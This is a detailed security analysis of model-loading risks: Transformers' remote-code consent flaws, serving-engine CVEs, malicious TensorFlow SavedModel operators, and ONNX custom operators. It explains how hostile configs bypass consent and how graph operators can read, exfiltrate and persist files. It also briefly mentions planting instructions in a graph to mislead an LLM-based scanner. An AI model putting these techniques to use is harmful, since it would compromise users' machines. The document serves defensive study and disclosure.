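The argument that this is real consent is somewhat persuasive. The flag is explicit and, in Transformers, off by default. Unlike the bytecode in a Keras Lambda layer, the code is ordinary text that anyone can read, and one expert who spots a problem can warn everyone else. In *Security considerations for trust_remote_code=True*, the commenter who defended the flag in Diffusers added that the feature is meant for people's own code, and that offering it doesn't mean they should run code from anonymous strangers.

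In practice, users often have to accept the code or go without the model. The permission is also all or nothing, so a user can't allow a modeling file to do arithmetic while denying it access to the network. The instructions for loading a model often come from the publisher whose code the user is being asked to trust. Model cards on Hugging Face include sample code that sets the flag, and Siddiq and colleagues found no warning about the risk beside it. The site does show warnings elsewhere, along with badges for verified organisations, but a badge confirms only who published a model, not that anyone has audited the code.

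Sometimes another program sets the remote code flag for the user. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, has a script that runs the original version of a model the user is converting. According to llama.cpp's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run*, a developer set the flag to true in that script because some models need custom code and the prompt was inconvenient. This is reasonable for developers testing a model they have chosen and examined, but people who run the script on a stranger's model won't see the prompt either.

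The flag is most useful to people who don't expect any code. Suppose someone downloads what looks like a retrained version of a common model, but an attacker has added a modeling file to it. Transformers will use its own implementation by default, or stop and ask for permission if the file is presented as defining a new architecture. A request to run remote code should look suspicious for such an ordinary model. The flag is much less useful to people who have already decided to try a new model, because they expect to need custom code. An attacker who advertises a new architecture therefore has a plausible reason to ask them to set the flag.

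OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before they publish it, instead of leaving the decision to users. This means someone with relevant knowledge has at least looked at the code. Such review is manageable for 16 repositories, but it would be harder for Hugging Face, which receives thousands of new models a day.

Hugging Face could make consent more informative without reviewing everything itself. The loader has the commit hash, so it could record the user's approval of that version, then show the differences and ask again when the code changes. This would help users willing to read a short change but not an entire modeling file, though it wouldn't protect them from hostile code in the first version.

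Recent changes to Transformers have mostly been fixes for cases where the loader didn't ask for consent when it should have. Two fixes from 2026 apply to custom text-generation code. One, recorded by SemanticDiff, covers files in a local folder. The other stops the loader from writing a file before it asks, a flaw that CERT/CC reported and that affected versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. Users can now refuse more reliably, but they know no more than before about the code they agree to run.

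Adding architectures to the library may help more, because users can then load those models without consenting to remote code. By August 2026, Transformers included DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5, although the instructions for the newer Kimi K3 still set the flag. To benefit from native support, people also have to stop setting the flag for models that no longer need it. A tutorial from the week of a model's release may stay online for years, and anyone who copies its loading call still allows the repository's code to run.

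## Can a repository get around a refusal? Flaws in the Transformers loader

In 2026, Hugging Face fixed three flaws in how Transformers handled consent to remote code. Two let a repository run Python code even though the user had refused, and the third saved a Python file to disk before asking. Other programs that load models from the Hub had similar flaws. Leaving the consent flag off, as standard advice recommends, therefore did not always protect users.

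### Kernels and the attention setting

A *kernel* here is a small program that performs one of a model's operations quickly on a particular kind of processor. PyTorch's operations are general-purpose, and hardware makers and volunteers write faster versions for specific machines. These are hard to install because compiled code has to match the graphics processor and its supporting software. According to Hugging Face's *Kernels*, the company keeps ready-made versions on the Hub, and the library detects the user's hardware and downloads the right one. One operation that benefits is *attention*, the step in which a language model works out how much each token should influence the others.

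Transformers gained this feature in March 2025, with version 4.50.0. A kernel comes as a Python package, so importing it runs code, just as importing a modeling file does. But the developers treated kernels as a way to speed up a model and didn't apply the consent flag to them. That was tolerable as long as the user chose the kernel. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that a model's author could choose the kernel starting with version 4.56.0, released on August 29, 2025.

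The author did this through `config.json`. When Transformers built its configuration object, it set a few known values and then copied every other entry in the file onto the object, whatever its name. The file could therefore set `_attn_implementation_internal`, which records which version of attention to use. The leading underscore is a Python convention for values that only the library should set, but Python doesn't enforce it. If the value looked like a repository name, the library treated it as the name of a kernel on the Hub, downloaded the package and imported it.

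An attacker therefore needed a plausible model in one repository and hostile code in another. The model's repository didn't have to contain any Python, so a user who searched it for code would have found none. The code ran during an ordinary `from_pretrained()` call, with no prompt or warning.

Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of this. When the library read a downloaded configuration, it discarded the public version of the attention setting and used the caller's choice instead. But it removed the internal version only when saving a configuration, not when reading one, which is when a hostile file does its damage.

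Sources disagree about who was exposed to this flaw, CVE-2026-4372. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372* lists all Transformers versions before 5.3.0 as affected and doesn't mention any other software. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and says the victim must also have installed the optional `kernels` package. The narrower account is more convincing because it identifies the change that made the attack possible, and versions before 4.50.0 had no kernel downloads to exploit. The documentation also confirms that Transformers needs the package to load kernels.

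Pluto Security argues that this requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because people who run models on expensive hardware are the most likely to install the package. But the requirement probably also reduced the risk. According to Pluto Security's own figures, people downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times between the release of 4.56.0 and the fix, and `kernels` about 1.7 million times. Downloads are a rough guide to installations, but the gap is so wide that most copies of the vulnerable versions were probably safe from this attack.

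### A quick fix and a late warning

Pluto Security reported the flaw on February 23, 2026 through the bug-bounty platform Huntr, where an automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate of one from 2024. The researchers then contacted Hugging Face through GitHub, and the company released the fix in version 5.3.0 on March 4.

The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of kernel repairs, but gave no severity and did not indicate that a model could run code. The CVE was published on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Around that time, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads. Better notice might have lowered that share, but probably not to zero, since many Keras users also stayed on old versions after well-publicised fixes.

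The fix has two parts. First, when Transformers copies settings from the file, it now skips two internal entries, one for attention and a similar one for a model's *experts*, which are sections that only some inputs use. Pluto Security objects that this blocklist depends on developers anticipating every dangerous entry. Second, Transformers now loads attention kernels without further permission only from `kernels-community`, an organisation on the Hub that Hugging Face trusts. This part is more reliable because it applies however the kernel's name reached the library. Pluto Security describes the permission for other kernels as `trust_remote_code=True`, but Hugging Face's *Loading kernels*, written for version 5.9, gives a separate option, `allow_all_kernels=True`. With separate options, a user who accepts a model's Python code doesn't automatically accept kernels from strangers.

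Pluto Security doesn't report any attack that used the flaw. To show how quickly a malicious repository can spread, it cites a case that HiddenLayer disclosed in May 2026. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which carried a program that stole passwords and keys, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with roughly 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The download count doesn't measure infections, because victims had to run a script themselves. In an attack using the kernel flaw, they would only have had to load the model.

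### A consent flag stored in the model

LightGlue is a model that matches points between two photographs of the same scene. It relies on a second model to find the points, so its `config.json` also contains settings for that model. Transformers interprets those settings with a second loading call, which has its own `trust_remote_code` option. Transformers took the value of that option from `config.json` when it should have used the user's setting. An attacker could write "true" there, and the inner call would import the attacker's Python even if the user had passed `False` to the outer call.

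CVE-2026-5241 is in one respect worse than the kernel flaw, because a file in the repository supplied the permission that the loader was supposed to get from the user. The attack also needed no optional package. The victim had to load a repository that presented itself as a LightGlue model, but the attacker could arrange this, because the general-purpose loading call picks the model class from the repository's `config.json`.

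The published version ranges conflict here too. The description names only 5.2.0, which was the version the researcher examined, according to the original report's title. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) lists every version up to 5.2.0 as affected, including releases from years before the library supported LightGlue. The official CVE record lists all versions before 5.5.0 and links to the change that fixed the problem. The fix version, 5.5.0, is the most useful of these figures. Anyone who upgraded to 5.3.0 to fix the kernel flaw should assume they still have this one and move to at least 5.5.0.

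### Saving the file before asking

CERT/CC described the third flaw in September 2026. A repository can include a Python file, `custom_generate/generate.py`, that changes how a model produces text. Transformers copied this file into its module cache before asking for consent.

This flaw is much less serious than arbitrary code execution. A Python file on disk does nothing until a program imports it, and Transformers did not import it if the user declined. The attacker also couldn't choose where the file went, so they couldn't use the flaw to overwrite a startup script or an installed package. Still, a user who declines expects the library to leave the code alone, and Transformers had already copied the file by then and did not delete it afterwards.

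CERT/CC also warned that when programs reuse the cache, a later load of a trusted model might pick up the attacker's file. Hugging Face rejected this, and its argument is strong. Each cached file's path includes its commit hash, so files from two repositories can't end up in the same place. The company invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate the attack. It also disputed the severity score of 7.8 in OSV's *CVE-2026-80047*, because that score is based on a complete compromise of the machine, and proposed 4.3, which fits the published facts better.

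In the first version of its advisory, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), CERT/CC listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and said that no fix was available. Hugging Face had not yet provided a statement. On September 24, CERT/CC corrected the range to 4.57.0 through 5.16.1, with the fix in 5.17.0, released on September 9. Anyone who had relied on the first range could have upgraded to 5.9.0 and still had the flaw.

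Hugging Face also explains in its statement how the error arose. The function for loading these files first appeared in version 4.52 and originally asked for consent before downloading anything. Developers reversed the order in 4.57.0. In the 4.57 series, an ordinary loading call saved the file; from 5.0.0, this happened only if the user requested custom text generation. The kernel flaw similarly came from a later change, which was meant to simplify how the library selects attention.

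### Checking one thing and loading another

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, has its own loader and consent check. A model in Diffusers is a *pipeline* of several components, and its repository may contain Python code for the pipeline or for a component. The loader checked for custom code during the download step, then read the files again to decide what to import. Any custom code that it found only in the second step would run without consent.

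OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three ways a repository could get around a refusal to run its code. If a user took the model from one repository and the pipeline code from another, the loader checked the list of files in the first but ran code from the second. If the model was already on the user's disk, the loader skipped the download and the check that came with it. It would then run pipeline code from the Hub or component code from the local folder. In two of these cases, the attacker first had to persuade the user to name the second repository in the loading call.

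*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes two more flaws that required no such persuasion. In the first, a mishandled empty value made the second step treat a file with a particular name as custom code, although the check had ignored it. The second arose because Diffusers requested the configuration first and the remaining files separately, and each request fetched the newest version at that moment. If the repository's owner added malicious code between the two requests, the check examined the harmless version and the loader ran the malicious one. Zaban and Shani measured the gap between requests at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could hardly target a specific person that way, but the owner of a popular model could switch repeatedly between versions and run the code on a fraction of downloaders' machines.

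Only the last of the five flaws depends on timing, although Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, classify them all as problems of timing between checking something and using it. In the other four, the loader checked the wrong files or didn't check at all, so a faster loader would have had the same flaws.

Zaban and Shani also found a timing problem in Transformers that affects users who have agreed to run a repository's code. Some loading calls didn't pass on the configuration's commit hash when they fetched the Python file, so the user could receive newer code than the version available when loading began. Transformers gives only its usual warning about new files. Hugging Face acknowledged the report, but Zaban and Shani don't name a fixed version. Pinning the code to a commit hash avoids the problem.

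### Serving engines

Companies often run language models through a *serving engine*, a program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests from many users. Two popular ones, vLLM and SGLang, use Transformers to read model repositories and offer the same consent flag. Both have run remote code even when the operator had refused it.

| CVE | Engine | Why the refusal failed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
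|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-66448 | vLLM | one configuration class ran code named in `auto_map` | before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| 2026-22807 | vLLM | the startup routine ran code named in `auto_map` | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 |
| 2026-27893 | vLLM | two model files always set the flag to true | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
| 2026-7669 | SGLang | a second attempt to load the tokenizer set the flag to true | up to 0.5.9 | possibly 0.6.0 |

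The first vLLM flaw was in the configuration class for an NVIDIA model that handles images and text. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) explains that the `auto_map` entry could point to a second repository, so an attacker could publish a harmless-looking model and keep the hostile code elsewhere. Weeks after the developers repaired that class, OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reported that vLLM also ran the code named in `auto_map` entries at startup, without checking the flag. The attacker needed no access to the running service but had to influence which model the operator loaded.

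The third flaw remained after both repairs. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) traces it to vLLM's own code for two models, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, which passed `trust_remote_code=True` when it loaded certain components. A developer adding support for a model that needs custom code would write this because the model won't load otherwise. But the setting also allows code from any other repository that claims to contain the same kind of model. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) is evidently a second CVE record for the same flaw, since it names the same two files. It lists even the latest version as affected, but it is based on version 0.14.1 and doesn't seem to account for the later fix.

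SGLang's developers appear to have made a similar choice for convenience. Transformers 5 returns a generic tokenizer when it doesn't recognise a model's tokenizer. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7669*, SGLang then reloaded the tokenizer with the flag set to true, without logging anything. The developers did not respond to the person who reported this. PT Security's *Sgl · Sglang · CVE-2026-7669* lists all versions before 0.6.0 as affected, which suggests but doesn't confirm that 0.6.0 fixed the flaw.

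### Would one central check be enough?

The caller should decide whether remote code may run, and the loader should check that decision before it acts on anything in the repository. In the kernel and LightGlue flaws, the attacker's file controlled whether remote code could run. Transformers checked for permission too late in the `custom_generate` case, and Diffusers mostly checked the wrong files or none. The later engine flaws differ a little because a programmer had already hard-coded permission, so the attacker only had to supply something to run.

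Hugging Face's repair of Diffusers is the best evidence for a central check. In version 0.38.0, the developers moved the check from the download step into the one function that every custom Python file must pass through. This fixed the three variants that OSV describes and, according to Zaban and Shani, the other two. A check in the equivalent Transformers function would have prevented the early write, because that function saves the file. It would probably also have stopped the first two vLLM flaws, in which vLLM called a Transformers function that imports code without checking for consent itself.

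However, a central check can act only on the answer it receives, and that answer would have been yes for LightGlue, vLLM's two model files and SGLang's second attempt. To prevent this, a library could record the user's answer in the outermost loading call and let inner calls make it stricter but never looser. The record would also need protection, or a hostile model could change it, as happened with Keras's safe-mode setting. In Transformers, the answer would have to be stored where entries copied from `config.json` can't overwrite it.

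Code can also run by a route that the central function doesn't cover. Kernels had a separate downloader, and the libraries that passed model settings to Hydra called functions already on the user's machine. Hugging Face has since added a check to the kernel downloader. Its *🤗 Kernels* (2026) announced in July that the `kernels` package now loads only from trusted publishers by default, which also protects programs that use it without Transformers. Developers can also sign kernels so that users can detect a fake uploaded through a stolen account, but in July the package didn't yet verify signatures when loading.

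Pluto Security doubts that such repairs will ever be complete. It notes that PyTorch had a comparable failure in 2025, when a crafted file could run code despite `weights_only=True`, and recommends treating every model load as code execution, whatever the options. That is sensible advice for a server that holds valuable credentials. But Transformers has an easier task than Keras. The Keras loader has to determine which functions and layers are safe for a stranger to use, while Transformers only has to check that the user has agreed before importing anything from a repository.

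Developers could test this automatically by building a harmless dummy repository for each supported architecture and loading them all with the flag off. Each repository would contain Python files that record when they run and a configuration that tries to turn consent on. The test would fail if any file ran. It would very likely have caught the LightGlue flaw and the flaws in vLLM's two model files before release, and developers could repeat it whenever they reorganised the loading code.

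## Is a computation graph harmless? TensorFlow SavedModel

The flaws in the Transformers loader all involved Python files from a repository. A TensorFlow SavedModel consists mainly of a computation graph and normally contains no Python, so users have no comparable permission to grant when loading one. The graph can still read and write files on the user's machine, because TensorFlow has operators that do this and a model's author can use any of them.

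### What the folder holds

A SavedModel is a folder with up to five parts, according to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| `saved_model.pb` | the graph and its signatures |
| `variables/` | the weights, as a training checkpoint |
| `assets/` | files the graph uses, such as a vocabulary list |
| `assets.extra/` | files for people or other tools, which TensorFlow ignores |
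| `fingerprint.pb` | hashes that identify the contents |

A *signature* is a named entry point that specifies which arrays a function in the graph takes and returns, so a program can use the model without knowing how it works inside. In the guide's example, an image classifier has a signature called `serving_default`. A SavedModel's fingerprint can show that two copies of a model differ, but it doesn't show who made them, since anyone who alters a model can save it with a new fingerprint.

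TensorFlow produces the graph by *tracing*, which means running the author's Python function once and recording its TensorFlow operations. Another example in the guide multiplies an input by a stored number and prints a message. The saved graph keeps the multiplication but not the message, because Python's ordinary `print` isn't a TensorFlow operation. A program can load this model, change the stored number to 2, pass in 3 and get 6. Passing in a list instead of a single number fails, because TensorFlow would have to trace the function again for the new kind of input and no longer has the Python code.

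In exchange, the model can run without Python. Companies typically serve predictions from a dedicated program such as TensorFlow Serving, and related software runs models in web browsers and on phones. A researcher can give a SavedModel to an engineer who works in C++ without sending the model's source code. The recipient doesn't have to decide whether to run a stranger's modeling file, as they would with a model that needs remote code.

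### When the operators run

Each node in the graph specifies an operator and its settings, and the connections between nodes show where each operator's inputs come from. To run the graph, TensorFlow finds the compiled routine for each operator in the user's installation and calls it once its inputs are ready. The file therefore selects which installed routines run, much as hostile Keras and Hydra configurations selected installed functions. A graph has a narrower choice, because it can name only TensorFlow operators, not arbitrary Python functions. However, an older version of TensorFlow's security policy warned that the runtime "is not a sandbox". A running graph can read and write files, use the network and start other processes with the permissions of the program that runs it.

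Most operators run at inference, when a program calls one of the model's functions, but some run earlier. A language model may need to fill a table from a vocabulary file before its first prediction, and the loader can read such files from `assets/`, according to TensorFlow's overview of the format. TensorFlow's *Module*, a reference page for an older interface, describes the "main op", which defines a sequence of operators to run during loading.

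Security companies disagree about when a malicious SavedModel becomes dangerous. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* lists it as a loading threat, although both of its examples put the hostile operator in a function that runs only when someone calls the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* classifies the same abuse as a "runtime threat", triggered at inference. Inference is the usual trigger, but a model's author could in principle put a file operator in the loading sequence, so loading an untrusted SavedModel just to inspect it is also risky.

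### Operators that read and write files

`ReadFile` takes a path and returns the file's contents. `WriteFile` takes a path and some text, and creates or replaces the file. They are useful because a graph can prepare data as well as make predictions. For instance, an image classifier may accept the path of a photograph, then read, decode and classify it entirely within the graph. JFrog notes that many models use `ReadFile` this way, with a path from the user.

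The operators don't check whether a path is related to the model. If the author writes a fixed path into the graph, the model will try to read that file on every machine that runs it. In one of JFrog's examples, the model outputs the Linux list of user accounts, so anyone who can query the model can see the list.

The best clue to an author's intentions is where the path comes from. A path in the user's input probably leads to data the user chose, while a finished model rarely has a good reason to contain a fixed path outside its own folder. JFrog recommends listing the file operators in a suspicious model along with their inputs. But its sample script loads the model before examining it, and looks only at functions that have a signature. According to TensorFlow's guide, a custom module has no signatures by default, and a Python program can call its functions anyway. A safer checker would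 parse `saved_model.pb` without loading the model and examine every function. An attacker could still assemble the path from fragments or encode it, so that it appears only when the graph runs.

### Searching for less obvious operators

A scanner can easily flag `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` by name. Two groups of researchers have looked for less conspicuous operators that can also read and write files.

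In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 *persistent* functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0, which remain when TensorFlow saves a model. They used large language models to classify what these functions could do and identified five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. They then used 20 of the functions to build four attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the victim's network address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and Protect AI's scanner, ModelScan, detected none of the attacks.

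A persistent function isn't necessarily dangerous, and most of a model's arithmetic has to be persistent for the model to work. The researchers exploited 20 functions, less than 2% of the total. Others may also be open to abuse, but these 20 were enough for complete attacks.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, ran a similar search on TensorFlow 2.18.0. The researchers, who work at Palo Alto Networks, built an agent from a large language model and gave it the library's source code. For each file, the agent looked for functions that survive saving and judged whether an attacker could use them to read a file, write a file, send data or receive it. It could also consult TensorFlow's documentation and search the web, which helped it to distinguish a function's advertised purpose from a side effect. The researchers don't give a total, but they list seven examples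 that they checked by hand:

| Operator or function | Ordinary use | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | reading training data in records of equal length | reading a private file |
| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` | loading a vocabulary | reading a private file |
| `SaveSlices` | saving arrays | writing a file |
| `PrintV2` | printing messages | adding text to a file |
| `rpc_client` | connecting to another machine | receiving data from an attacker |
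| `rpc_call` | calling a function on another machine | sending data to an attacker |
| `DebugIdentity` | sending arrays to a debugging tool | sending data to an attacker |

These operators work as intended. One that reads equal-sized records can read any file if the records are one byte long. Another, `DebugIdentity`, passes an array along unchanged and sends a copy to an address specified in the graph, which is helpful when that address belongs to the developer's debugger. A hostile model could use the first to read a password file and the second to send it to an attacker, and still return a correct prediction.

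The scanners missed such attacks because they look for particular names. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, say that ModelScan relies on predefined lists of unsafe functions and operators. They consider it impractical to block legitimate framework functions, since harmless models depend on them. This argument is persuasive for operators that read data files, but less so for operators that send arrays to a debugger, which a finished model should rarely need. A scanner could reasonably flag every debugger operator and check the settings of those that read files.

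Zhu and colleagues proposed something close to this, according to Ali and Case. Their method would parse the graph, find the operators that an attacker could exploit and check their settings for suspicious file paths and network addresses. It would need updating as TensorFlow adds operators, and it could miss paths that the graph computes while running.

Nabeel and Starov would instead give the graph to a large language model after ordinary scanners had found nothing. The language model would identify operators that can access files or the network, then look for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file from it and sending the contents to another machine. It would then decide whether the model was malicious and explain why. Looking at sequences makes sense because reading a file is ordinary on its own, but sending its contents to another machine may not be. Nabeel and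 Starov don't report how many malicious models this approach caught or how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged. An attacker could also put instructions in the graph to mislead the language model.

Scanners still had gaps as of November 2026. Ali and Case tested several on 29 published evasion techniques, including the TensorFlow attacks, and no static scanner caught them all. Attackers may not need such techniques yet. Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 public models and found 41 malicious ones. A scanner that reads only pickle detected 80% of those, so most used pickle, the older and simpler method.

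### From a written file to running code

Nabeel and Starov didn't find an operator that would directly run a program of the attacker's choice, so their second demonstration does it indirectly. The graph requests a malicious program from the attacker's server. Since the attacker doesn't know the victim's user name, the graph then finds the victim's home folder with `MatchingFiles`, an operator that data pipelines use to list their input files. It saves the program there and adds a line to the command shell's startup script.

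The victim receives a normal prediction, and the program runs the next time the shell starts. The delay makes the cause harder to trace, because the victim may have closed the model hours or days earlier.

Adding text to a startup script is also less noticeable than replacing the whole script. `WriteFile` would erase the user's existing settings, and the user might notice that the terminal looks different, whereas `PrintV2` can add a line and leave the rest unchanged. JFrog's example uses `WriteFile` to replace the list of permitted SSH keys, which the Keras download attack could also do. The attacker then doesn't have to wait for the victim to do anything, but must be able to connect to the machine over SSH.

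A researcher's laptop is usually vulnerable to these methods. A prediction server may not be if it runs in a container with read-only files, where nobody opens a terminal and each restart restores the original contents. An attacker could still steal any data the server can read, unless its operator also restricts network access.

### How Python can return

TensorFlow's `tf.py_function` operator calls a Python function from inside a graph. Developers use it for steps that TensorFlow's other operators don't cover. An attacker can't use it to carry code to someone else's machine, because TensorFlow saves only a reference to the function, not its code, and the reference works only in the program that created it.

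This weakens Nabeel and Starov's demonstrations, because both of their printed programs use `tf.py_function`, one to turn a file's contents into text and the other to handle the response from the attacker's server. As printed, they would probably fail once a victim loaded the saved model in a new program. But the operators in the table survive saving, and an attacker could try to replace the Python step with ordinary operators.

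The evidence for Zhu and colleagues' attacks is stronger because other researchers have run them. Digregorio and colleagues used all four to test a tool that monitors what a model does to the machine, and it detected every one. The tool can detect only behaviour that occurs, so the attacks must have had real effects.

A SavedModel created from a Keras model can also contain Python code. Its folder may include an extra file, `keras_metadata.pb`, which describes the model's Keras layers. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* warns that this description can contain a Lambda layer with stored Python code. Nabeel and Starov present SavedModel as free of this problem, which is true of the graph but not of every file in the folder.

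Whether the code runs depends on the loader. Keras's older loader uses the metadata to rebuild the original layers, including any Lambda layers. TensorFlow's `tf.saved_model.load` uses the graph and ignores the metadata. The same folder could therefore run an attacker's stored Python when loaded with the older Keras loader but not with `tf.saved_model.load`. In Keras 3, `load_model` no longer accepts SavedModel folders, so this mainly affects people still using Keras 2.

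### LiteRT and custom operators

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, runs models on phones and other small devices. It stores the graph and weights in the compact FlatBuffers format, and developers can convert models to it from TensorFlow, PyTorch, JAX and Keras. According to Palo Alto Networks, LiteRT supports only some of TensorFlow's operators, along with a core set of its own, but a LiteRT file may still contain `WriteFile` or similar operators, with the same risks as in a SavedModel. The consequences are usually smaller on a phone because the operating system keeps each app away from most other apps' files. A LiteRT model on a server or laptop doesn't have that protection unless someone adds it.

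Both formats also accept custom operators, which developers write when the standard ones are too slow or can't do what they need. Palo Alto Networks' scanner reports any operator it doesn't recognise, because the code behind it could be malicious. However, the model file contains only the operator's name and settings. The compiled code is in a separate library, which the user installs or an app's developer includes, and the model doesn't work without it. An attacker therefore has to persuade the victim to install the library, and such a request deserves at least as much suspicion as a request to set `trust_remote_code=True`.

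### An allowlist instead of a sandbox

The older version of TensorFlow's security policy described permitting "only a few safe Ops" as a common solution and "possible in theory", but still recommended a sandbox. The current policy doesn't mention such an allowlist.

An operator allowlist should be easier to enforce than the allowlists in Keras and Hydra. Operators come from a fixed set, each name maps to a known routine, and a graph can't use a permitted operator to reach Python's built-in functions. A checker could read `saved_model.pb` and reject the model if any function contained an operator that wasn't on the allowlist. Many finished models need little more than arithmetic, so a fairly short allowlist might cover them.

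An allowlist would also catch some attacks that testing could miss. The older policy gives the example of a graph with a harmless branch and an unsafe one, where a value stored with the weights determines which runs. The model could behave normally in testing and run the unsafe branch later, when the value changed. Checking the whole graph against an allowlist would find the unsafe branch even if it never ran during testing.

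If the loader blocked file access, some legitimate models would fail, including those that open a photograph from a path or load a vocabulary. The loader could make an exception for files inside the model's own folder, but it would then need reliable protection against path traversal.

The more serious problem is that a permitted operator may have a bug. An attacker can build a graph that gives an arithmetic operator settings no ordinary model would use, and a memory error in the compiled code could then let the attacker run commands. The older policy treated such a bug in matrix multiplication as a vulnerability, but didn't object to a file-writing operator writing a file. The current policy counts memory errors as vulnerabilities only if an attacker can exploit them through a benign model, so anyone who relies on an allowlist is depending on protection that TensorFlow's maintainers don't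 promise. An allowlist also can't prevent a model from using up the machine's memory, since even an operator that repeats an array can require more memory than the machine has.

An allowlist is still worth having as an extra check. It would stop the published file and network attacks without anyone needing to recognise a particular sequence of operators. Attackers would then have to find a memory error, which takes more skill. An allowlist could replace a sandbox only if someone also took responsibility for testing the permitted operators against hostile graphs.

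### Moving to another format

Palo Alto Networks recommends avoiding SavedModel where possible, and points out that Keras 3 deprecates it in favour of `.keras`. Because a `.keras` file lists layers instead of operators, its author can't insert a `WriteFile` operator directly. Keras's safe mode has repeatedly had flaws, but its developers fix them, whereas TensorFlow's developers don't treat a hostile SavedModel as a vulnerability.

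Many people can't make the change because they chose SavedModel for deployment. A `.keras` file needs Keras and therefore Python, while a server written in C++ needs a graph. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges in its entry on custom operators that SavedModel remains the universal format for TensorFlow, and JAX users can also export their programs to it. JFrog's description of SavedModel as a legacy format is accurate only for Keras.

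Users could get most of the benefit of both formats by exchanging models as `.keras` files and creating the SavedModel themselves. A company would load the `.keras` file in isolation with safe mode on, export a graph from it and put that graph on its servers. The graph would come from the company's own installation of Keras rather than from a stranger. This works for models made of standard layers. If a model has custom layers, the company needs the source code for those layers and must decide whether to trust it.

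TensorFlow's developers have not blocked these attacks, and their policy gives no reason to expect that they will. Zhu and colleagues reported the attacks to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and were working with all three when they published the paper in May 2025. Most changes since then have been in other software. For example, scanners check for file operators, and a 2026 fix made Keras safe mode refuse external SavedModels. `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` can still read and write files when a program runs a graph with plain TensorFlow.

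## Does a fixed list of operators close the path? ONNX

TensorFlow graphs can read and write files because TensorFlow has operators that do so. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is also a graph format, but its standard operators only calculate. They do arithmetic, rearrange arrays, and handle conditions and loops. None of them opens a file chosen by the model's author, contacts another machine, or starts a program. This helps explain why scikit-learn's developers rank ONNX first for security.

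ONNX still leaves two openings for an attacker: a model can use operators from outside the standard set, and it can keep its weights in separate files that it refers to by path. Custom operators are hard to exploit with a model file alone. Loading weights by path led to a series of flaws between 2022 and 2026, most of which let a model read files it should not have been able to reach.

### Operators without code

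ONNX's specification defines how to store a computation graph and lists the operators that every implementation must support. Its developers describe operators as "abstract interfaces", meaning that the format defines what an operator does but not how it is implemented. For an addition, the file contains the name `Add`, and the program running the model supplies the code, which can differ between a phone and a server.

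The standard set is small enough for people to review. Version 19 had 186 operators, according to Microsoft, and the ONNX 1.23.0 documentation lists version 28 as current. Zhu and colleagues counted 1,083 persistent functions in TensorFlow, although the two counts don't measure quite the same thing.

The `onnx` package reads, writes and checks model files, and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs the models. Each has its own code for finding a model's weights, so they have had separate flaws.

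As in TensorFlow, an otherwise harmless operator can have a memory bug that a hostile graph could trigger, and ONNX Runtime's developers have fixed many of these. Version 1.24.3 fixed one that allowed out-of-bounds reads and writes, and version 1.29.0, released in August 2026, added missing checks to more than a dozen operators. The release notes don't describe a working attack using any of these bugs.

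The developers list these repairs as security fixes, though TensorFlow's policy would exclude many such bugs. However, the maintainers make no such commitment for the reference implementation, a simple program for running models that is also included in the `onnx` package. ONNX (2026) warns in its security assurance case that this program is not yet safe for production use on untrusted inputs. The assurance case also excludes attacks that exhaust a machine's memory. scikit-learn's advice to run ONNX models in a sandbox is therefore still reasonable.

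### Custom operators and the missing library

Like TensorFlow, ONNX accepts custom operators. A researcher may need one for a new kind of layer, or a company may want to include text preparation in the graph so it doesn't have to rewrite that step for each device.

ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* explains the process. The developer writes a C++ class that gives the operator's name, its inputs and outputs, and the routine that computes the result. They then compile it into a *shared library*, a file of machine code that other programs can load, such as a `.dll` on Windows or a `.so` on Linux. An application uses it as follows:

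1. It gives ONNX Runtime the path to the library.
2. ONNX Runtime loads the library and calls a function in it named `RegisterCustomOps`, which adds the new operators to the application's settings.
3. The application opens the model with those settings.
4. When the graph reaches a custom operator, ONNX Runtime calls the library's routine for it.

The application chooses the library. As with TensorFlow's custom operators, the model file only names the operator, and the model won't run if no registered library has an operator with that name. For example, in GitHub's *onnx custom operator*, a developer who followed a tutorial for an operator called PyOp reports the error "PyOp is not a registered function/op".

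An attacker therefore also has to get the victim to install and register a malicious library, perhaps through instructions on the model card. An attacker who manages that hardly needs the model, because a shared library can run code as soon as a program loads it.

The attacker's other option is to misuse a library that the victim has already registered. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a single custom operator contains an entire second model in the format of Intel's OpenVINO software. ONNX Runtime passes that data to OpenVINO, which builds and runs the inner model. An application that registers this operator therefore lets the file's author feed data to a second loader, which ONNX's list of operators does not restrict.

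### Python functions as operators

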